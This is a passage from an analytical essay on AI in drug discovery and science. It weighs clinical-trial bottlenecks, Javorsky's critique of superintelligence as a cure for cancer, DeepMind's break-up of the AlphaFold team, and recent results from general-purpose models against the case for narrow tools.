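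Isomorphic Labs hasn't yet announced a trial in people. In February, Hassabis told Fortune that the company had about 17 drug programmes and would start moving towards clinical trials by the end of the year if its early work on cancer drugs succeeded. In May he declined to give a date, according to Fortune's *Demis Hassabis on his rush to ‘solve all disease’* (2026). In its November announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported "positive preclinical results" (from before any tests in people) in cancer and immune disease. MoveTheNeedle.news pointed out that the company didn't publish the data or say which drug would enter trials first.

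The investments show that well-informed people expect Isomorphic to succeed, but they can't show that a drug works. The lack of a trial isn't strong evidence of failure, because drugs take so long to develop. Hill and Stein give 10 to 15 years as typical, and cite the HIV drug saquinavir as unusually fast. Biologists published the structure of its target in 1989, and the FDA approved the drug in 1995, after regulators had created faster procedures for the AIDS epidemic. A drug that started from an AlphaFold prediction in July 2021 would reach patients in 2027 at that speed, and between 2031 and 2036 at the usual one.

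Isomorphic's drug design engine is a collection of specialised models, but the company says it combines them with AI agents that "navigate and reason over" biological systems. If one of its drugs succeeds, supporters of narrow AI and supporters of general AI will therefore both be able to claim some of the credit.

### Where drugs fail

New drugs go through three main phases of testing in people. Phase 1 tests safety and dose, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 compares it with the alternatives in a large group. AIAIAI.FYI gives the FDA's rough success rates as 70 percent, 33 percent and 25 to 30 percent. The chance of passing all three is the product of the rates. With 27.5 percent for Phase 3, it is

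0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 ≈ 0.064

or about 6 percent. AI seems to have helped most with the first phase so far. Dubach, in an online essay, cites a 2024 analysis in which AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1 between 80 and 90 percent of the time. The table shows how much improvements at different points would matter.

| Assumption | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rates | 70% | 33% | 27.5% | 6.4% |
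| AI raises Phase 1 to 90% | 90% | 33% | 27.5% | 8.2% |
| Every drug passes Phase 1 | 100% | 33% | 27.5% | 9.1% |
| AI doubles the Phase 2 rate | 70% | 66% | 27.5% | 12.7% |

Even with perfect safety in Phase 1, about nine out of ten drugs would still fail later. Better results in Phase 2 would help more, but they require a better understanding of disease. An essay in ProMarket distinguishes between drugs that fail because the molecule is wrong and drugs that fail because the idea about the disease is wrong. It argues that AI has largely solved the first problem and barely touched the second. One of its examples is Recursion, an AI drug company that dropped its leading drug in 2025 when early signs of a benefit didn't last.

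"Barely touched" may be slightly too harsh, since Insilico's AI picked the target for rentosertib and the early results in patients were good. But AlphaFold helps mainly with the molecule, and Hassabis has said that knowing a protein's structure is "only one small part" of finding a drug.

### Javorsky's argument about cancer

*AI vs Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) questions the promise that superintelligence will cure cancer. Javorsky directs a programme at FLI, the organisation Tegmark leads. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, she argued that the main obstacles are poor data, slow trials and badly designed institutions, and that more intelligence wouldn't remove them.

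She first pointed out that, by some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now takes 73 days, yet the number of new treatments that regulators approve has stayed roughly flat. She thinks there are already more scientists than laboratories can equip. If more knowledge and more scientists haven't produced more cures, she doubts that more intelligence will.

She bases her point about data on AlphaFold, which she calls a data story as much as an AI story because it depended on the PDB. The United States has public collections of genetic data and scans from cancer patients, but she says it lacks a national, interoperable one that scientists can work with. Cancer is also more complicated than protein folding, because it changes over time and differs between patients and even between parts of one tumour.

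Clinical trials are slow for reasons that computers can't remove. A cancer trial usually has to follow patients for five or six years to find out whether a treatment helps. Companies can use AI to design thousands of new molecules, but that doesn't increase the number of patients available to test them on. Javorsky rejected the COVID-19 vaccines as a counterexample, because people fall ill within about ten days of catching the virus, and scientists had already worked on the vaccine technology for over a decade.

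Some obstacles are economic rather than scientific. Several companies have found promising new antibiotics, some with AI, but doctors should use them as rarely as possible so that bacteria don't become resistant. A company can't earn much from such a drug, so it may never pay for the final trials.

Javorsky wants more AI in medicine, but of a different kind, with more spending on specialised tools, cheaper manufacturing and data. Her model for data collection is UK Biobank, which follows 500,000 people for decades and measures thousands of things about their bodies. She contrasted the at least $540 billion that companies planned to spend on superintelligence and its infrastructure in 2026 with the US National Cancer Institute's budget of $7.2 billion.

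The budget comparison is weaker than it sounds. The institute is only one funder of cancer research, and investors who gave up on data centres wouldn't necessarily pay for hospitals or laboratories instead. Enthusiasm for AI has also brought money into medicine. Isomorphic alone has raised more than the institute spends in a year.

Her argument from the growth of knowledge has a gap too. Having more papers doesn't make people better able to use them, and progress may be slow partly because no one can read everything relevant. More intelligence could help with that. She also said that AI does better in physics and mathematics because biology has no basic rules to work from. AlphaFold is evidence against this, since it learned to predict protein shapes from examples after decades in which physics alone hadn't been enough.

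Her points about data and trials are much harder to dispute. But they apply to specialised tools as well as to superintelligence, so they can't show that tools would deliver nearly everything people hope for. They support the more modest conclusion that money for data and trials might save more lives than the same money spent on a bigger model.

### The reply that general agents would do more

Some supporters of general AI agree that intelligence in the laboratory isn't enough. But they argue that AI agents able to do many different jobs would improve health far more than AlphaFold, because such agents could also speed up the other industries that medicine depends on to discover, develop, manufacture and deliver treatments. More money for medical research in 1925 wouldn't have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners needed industries that didn't exist yet, such as large-scale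 liquid helium production. On this view, better medical AI by itself probably wouldn't cure cancer or reverse ageing for the same reason.

The same people think the benefits and dangers of such agents can't be separated. An agent that can do most jobs is useful because it can act in the world with little help, and it might be dangerous for the same reason. If they are right, anyone who insists on safe, narrow tools gives up most of the benefit.

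This reply answers part of Javorsky's argument. General agents could organise data from thousands of hospitals, find patients for trials, prepare applications to regulators and help factories make expensive treatments more cheaply. A system that only predicts protein shapes can't do any of these things. But agents couldn't make a rarely used antibiotic profitable. Governments would have to change how they pay for it, which they could do now.

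The MRI example shows that medical progress needs a broad economy, but people built the helium industry and the scanners without AGI. To show that AGI is necessary, its supporters would have to argue that people with good tools couldn't build the next such industries, or would take far too long. Many of the jobs listed above also might not need a fully independent agent. Aguirre's wider definition of tool AI includes general assistants under human control, which could do much of the paperwork.

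AlphaFold can't settle this dispute for either side. The argument for general agents is a forecast about systems with abilities that AlphaFold lacks, so AlphaFold's small effect on medicine so far is no evidence of how much those systems would achieve.

### How much slow trials limit both promises

Suppose that a new drug takes ten years, five of them in trials, and that AI makes all the other work k times as fast. If t is the share of the time that trials take, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

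1 / (t + (1 − t)/k)

If trials take half of the ten years needed to develop a drug, and AI makes the rest of the work ten times as fast, development as a whole becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did the rest instantly, development would be only twice as fast and would still take five years. On his podcast, Tristan Harris described Dario Amodei's hope of fitting 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Developing a single drug 10 to 20 times as fast would require trials to take no more than 5 to 10 percent of the present total, or six months to a year.

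Amodei's supporters can point out that progress also depends on how many drugs researchers test at once. Ten times as many trials could produce ten times as many treatments, even if each trial took as long as before. But the extra trials would need many more patients, and for rare diseases there may not be enough. Running more trials would work better if AI also chose the drugs well, so that fewer patients tried treatments that fail.

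Narrow tools have the same limit, and usually reach it sooner because each one speeds up only part of the work. Tegmark promises that tool AI can cure diseases, but those cures would also need years of testing, because a drug from a specialised system has to go through the same trials as one from a superintelligence.

But some of the delay isn't biological. Each patient in the current rentosertib trial will take the drug for one year, yet the results will come about three years after the first dose. Much of the remaining time is presumably spent recruiting about 320 patients at 47 hospitals and analysing the results. Better organisation could shorten that work, with or without AGI, but not the year of treatment. The HIV drugs also show that regulators can save years when they have a good enough reason.

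Slow trials don't reduce the number of lives lost by waiting for AGI, though. The earlier comparison assumed that AGI would end cancer deaths immediately, and a 20-year wait led to 200 million deaths. If its cures instead needed ten years of trials, cancer deaths would end after 30 years with the wait rather than 10 without it. The difference is still 20 years and 200 million lives, unless narrow tools prevent some of those deaths in the meantime.

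## Why DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team and what that implies

In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the team behind AlphaFold. If DeepMind did this because general systems have become a better way to do science, the break-up counts against the claim that narrow tools are enough. If it did so because of commercial pressure, the break-up is a problem for supporters of the general-AI laboratories, who promise more results like AlphaFold.

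### From Jumper's departure to Hassabis's new role

Jumper had moved away from biology before he left the company. Earlier in 2026 he and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, joined "Code Strike", a team Google had assembled to improve its AI's programming and catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. On 19 June Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic after nearly nine years. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Gemini, had announced his move to OpenAI only days before (Singh, 2026, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, Reuters). In a warm farewell, Jumper wrote that Hassabis "took a real chance" by letting him lead the AlphaFold team six months after his doctorate (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*).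 Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, decided to join him at Anthropic.

The Financial Times reported on 29 July that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors over the previous year, and that nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. DeepMind confirmed the moves. A spokesperson later said that many had happened more than a year earlier, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, published that August.

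If a quarter of a group leaves over the five years since the 2021 paper, the average loss is about 6 percent a year (1 − 0.75^(1/5)), which wouldn't be remarkable at most companies. Losing Jumper, Adler and Pritzel to the same rival was more serious. A DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that they were "instrumental, important, core members".

Biologists can still use AlphaFold's public database and prediction server, although some headlines, such as *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (Moon, 2026), made it sound as though AlphaFold itself was gone.

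On 5 August Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day. He became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* reproduces the messages that he and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, sent to staff. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. He also planned to do more at Isomorphic because he thought it was time to prove AI's value by helping to cure diseases like cancer. Cai of Reuters reported that he would have few direct reports and would work on how AGI might affect society.

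Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over. The Information thought the news didn't "mean much", because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory. Hassabis supported this in his message, writing that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". The change of title is therefore weak evidence of a change in direction.

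### Where the researchers went

DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team because its strategy had changed, according to Pushmeet Kohli, who founded and leads the company's AI for Science team. He told the Financial Times that DeepMind had spent the last nine years focusing on "grand challenges", with a concrete goal for each project, but that "the strategy has evolved". DeepMind used to build a team around a single problem such as protein folding. It now also builds systems on Gemini that can assist scientists in many fields and eventually automate parts of their research.

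The Decoder describes this as abandoning the old approach, but the researchers' new assignments suggest a smaller change. Some joined Gemini projects. Others moved to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics (the study of complete sets of DNA) or Isomorphic, which develops specialised models for drug design. These are still specific scientific problems, and at least some of the work on them uses narrow systems. DeepMind said the moves reflected its changing scientific priorities, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026).

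Nobody has published how many of the team moved to each area. If most went to Gemini, the break-up was a large shift towards general AI, but if most went to work on enzymes, fusion, genomics and drugs, DeepMind mainly moved its specialists from the problem they had solved to unsolved ones.

### Whether the task was finished

John Moult, a computational biologist who co-founded the CASP contest, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" the problem of predicting protein structures. He told Scientific American that the team's break-up was "not surprising". He thought DeepMind had chosen protein folding because the company could show clearly, even to itself, whether it had succeeded. "They did it," he said. "What's the next mission?" Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group developed some of the methods that AlphaFold built on, said she would have done exactly the same.

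Other groups are also continuing the work. In 2024 DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold 3 and let academics use the trained model. Independent groups have since built their own versions and extensions. Moult doubted that the break-up would seriously affect AlphaFold's usefulness.

Moult and Marks are credible because both know the field well and neither depends on DeepMind's reputation. But Moult also said that a "whole string" of related problems remains unsolved, such as predicting how proteins change shape as they work. Academic groups can maintain and improve AlphaFold, but they may not solve the next problem as quickly as DeepMind might have, since DeepMind was probably several years ahead of them in 2020.

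Also, the fact that the task was finished explains why people stopped working on protein structures, but not why Google moved one of its Nobel laureates to a team for AI programming when Moult could name several problems in his own field that needed solving.

### Whether competition drew people away

Google had a strong reason to want its best researchers on Gemini. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its planned June launch. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, and quoted Kavukcuoglu as telling staff that his "primary focus" was the plan for Gemini. AlphaFold brought Google prestige but little direct revenue, and Hassabis's decision to give it away had reportedly caused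 friction inside the company.

The Chinese technology publication 字母榜 argued that large companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, were reconsidering their AI-for-science teams because competition in AI now demanded so much talent and computing power. If so, the break-up is an example of what Hassabis regretted when he said he would rather have done more things like AlphaFold.

The timing only partly fits. The delays to Gemini in 2026 can't have caused the many moves that happened before August 2025. The pressure Google had faced from ChatGPT since late 2022 is too general to explain why particular people moved when they did. Code Strike is much better evidence, because Google created it to catch up with named rivals and put two of AlphaFold's main researchers on it.

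Despite the competition, investors will still fund specialised scientific AI when they hope to sell the result, as they have with Isomorphic. The work most at risk of losing funding is the kind that DeepMind gave away, such as the AlphaFold database, which helps thousands of laboratories but earns little for its owner.

### Whether general systems are now the better investment

Perhaps DeepMind changed its strategy because a general system that helps with every field is more useful to science than a team working on one problem. Kohli's explanation implies something like this, and other prominent researchers are working on the same assumption. On the day Hassabis changed roles, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, left to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. One of his co-founders, Oriol Vinyals, co-wrote the AlphaFold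 paper.

In February 2026 Jonah Cool of Anthropic, Jumper's new employer, called AlphaFold's achievement "incredible" but said the company instead wanted AI that works with scientists throughout their daily research. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that he expected AI agents to take over slow analysis and coordination so that people could make the discoveries.

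These choices show what some well-informed people believe, but they are weak evidence that the belief is true, since researchers also change jobs for money, freedom or colleagues they like. The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* calls an "AI scientist" a "bigger, vaguer goal" than folding a protein, so it will be harder to tell whether the work has succeeded.

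General-purpose models have produced some remarkable results. In October 2026, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each with three ways to satisfy it, can all be true at once. The algorithm refuted a well-known conjecture that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The record in biology is less clear. In September Anthropic announced that 950 Claude agents, working for 21 hours, had found an uncatalogued repeating pattern of DNA around a known enzyme. The pattern was in the genetic code of viruses (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). The company compared it with the pattern that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technology. *Biologists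 Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that biologists objected that finding such a pattern is often the easy part and that the discovery lies in working out what it does. It also reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already discovered the pattern. He often used Claude in his work and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations, which Anthropic denied.

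In a less disputed example from biology, general and narrow systems worked together. In August 2026 Anthropic asked two Claude models to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. The models succeeded on 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026), and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside laboratories tested the designs. Claude combined general reasoning with specialised protein-design software and other tools. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* explains that it had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to run them, equivalent to about 260 chips running throughout.

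This experiment supports a modest version of the case for general systems. Unlike AlphaFold, Claude could do much of the work of an expert who chooses and runs the tools. But it still needed those tools, so a laboratory that stopped building narrow systems would eventually limit what its general systems could do in biology.

### Why results in mathematics say less about biology

A computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic published a result that Claude had found about the Riemann zeta function, which is important in the study of prime numbers, together with a version that a computer could check. Readers therefore don't have to trust Claude's judgement. They only have to check that the formal statement means what Claude's paper claims.

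Biology has no equivalent. A computer can confirm that a DNA pattern is in a database, but only experiments can show what the pattern does in a cell. The table compares the results by how people can check them.

| Result | What produced it | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold at CASP14 | A narrow system | Compare its predictions with newly measured structures |
| Algorithm for 3-SAT | A general-purpose model | Check each step of the proof |
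| Protein binders | A general-purpose model running narrow tools | Make each protein and test whether it attaches |
| CRISPR-like pattern | General-purpose agents searching databases | Find out by experiment what the system does |

The speed of checking matters because AI models produce ideas so easily. Suppose a model has 1,000 ideas and 10 of them are right. If a computer can check each one in a minute, it will find all 10 in about 17 hours. If each idea instead needs a two-week experiment and the laboratory can run ten at a time, the search takes 200 weeks, or nearly four years. A model would therefore seem much more impressive in the first field than in the second, even if its rate of good ideas were the same in both.

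Faster laboratories would reduce this difference. Adaptyv Bio, which tested Claude's binders, lets people and AI agents send designs to its automated equipment over the internet. Such equipment is well suited to testing whether a protein attaches to its target, but finding out whether the protein cures anyone still takes trials in patients.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* calls validation the biggest question that AI-generated ideas raise for governments and research funders. One of its examples comes from microbiologist José Penadés's team at Imperial College London, which spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. A research system built on Gemini proposed the same explanation before the team had published it, but people knew the idea was right only because the team had already done the experiments.

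AI agents can also make mistakes in biology that are hard to notice. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that an agent might treat a partial genome as complete or mix records from two databases that follow different rules. Either mistake could invalidate a conclusion that looks reasonable. *Early verdicts on Claude Science*, published in The Scientist, reports that researchers who tried Anthropic's version of Claude for scientists found occasional mistakes and had to check its work carefully. A button that made the system review its own output improved its accuracy noticeably, but this kind of review can't establish what happens in a cell.

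AlphaFold also had an agreed score and new measurements to test it against, and general-purpose models have done best under similar conditions. The 3-SAT result is therefore strong evidence that general systems can make discoveries where results can be checked quickly, but much weaker evidence that they will do so in medicine, where both sides of the AGI debate make their largest promises.

### What the break-up means for the two uses of the prize

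Suppose first that DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team because it had finished its job. The case for the general-AI laboratories is then about as strong as before, because a laboratory can complete one project and start another without losing credit for the first. The case for narrow tools is slightly stronger, because AlphaFold has remained useful without the team that built it, and universities can improve it without building AGI. But AlphaFold's continued usefulness doesn't show that similar tools would work in other fields.

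If DeepMind broke up the team mainly because of competition, the laboratories' supporters have a harder case to make. If AlphaFold depended partly on patience and freedom from commercial pressure, a race to build the best general model could remove both, even if it brings in more money. Someone who wants more results like AlphaFold might then do better to fund a university, a public institute or a company like Isomorphic.

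Competition would also cause difficulties for supporters of narrow tools. Even if such tools could provide most of what people want, many of the people best able to build them now work on general systems. Tegmark could reply that this is a reason to stop the race, since a ban on uncontrollable AGI would free those people for other work. But some of them might lose interest, and so might investors. A government that wanted the benefits would probably have to pay for more of the research itself.

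A final possibility is that general systems have become the better investment for discovery. This would help the laboratories' argument most, because it supports the premise that more general systems will produce more results like AlphaFold. It would also weaken the claim that narrow tools can provide almost everything. The more modest claim that some great benefits don't require AGI would survive, since biologists already use AlphaFold.

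However, a better investment for Google isn't necessarily better for everyone else. A company can sell one general system to customers in every industry, so building one is attractive even if specialised systems would do more against a particular disease. General systems also pose dangers that AlphaFold hardly does. In August 2026 Anthropic was still blocking protein design on Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, because the same ability could help someone make a biological weapon.

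The success of general systems also wouldn't settle whether people need AGI. Under Aguirre's wider definition, a general model that runs protein-design software under reliable human control could count as tool AI. The disagreement would then be about how independently such a model should work and whether people can keep control of it, and AlphaFold's Nobel Prize isn't evidence on either question.
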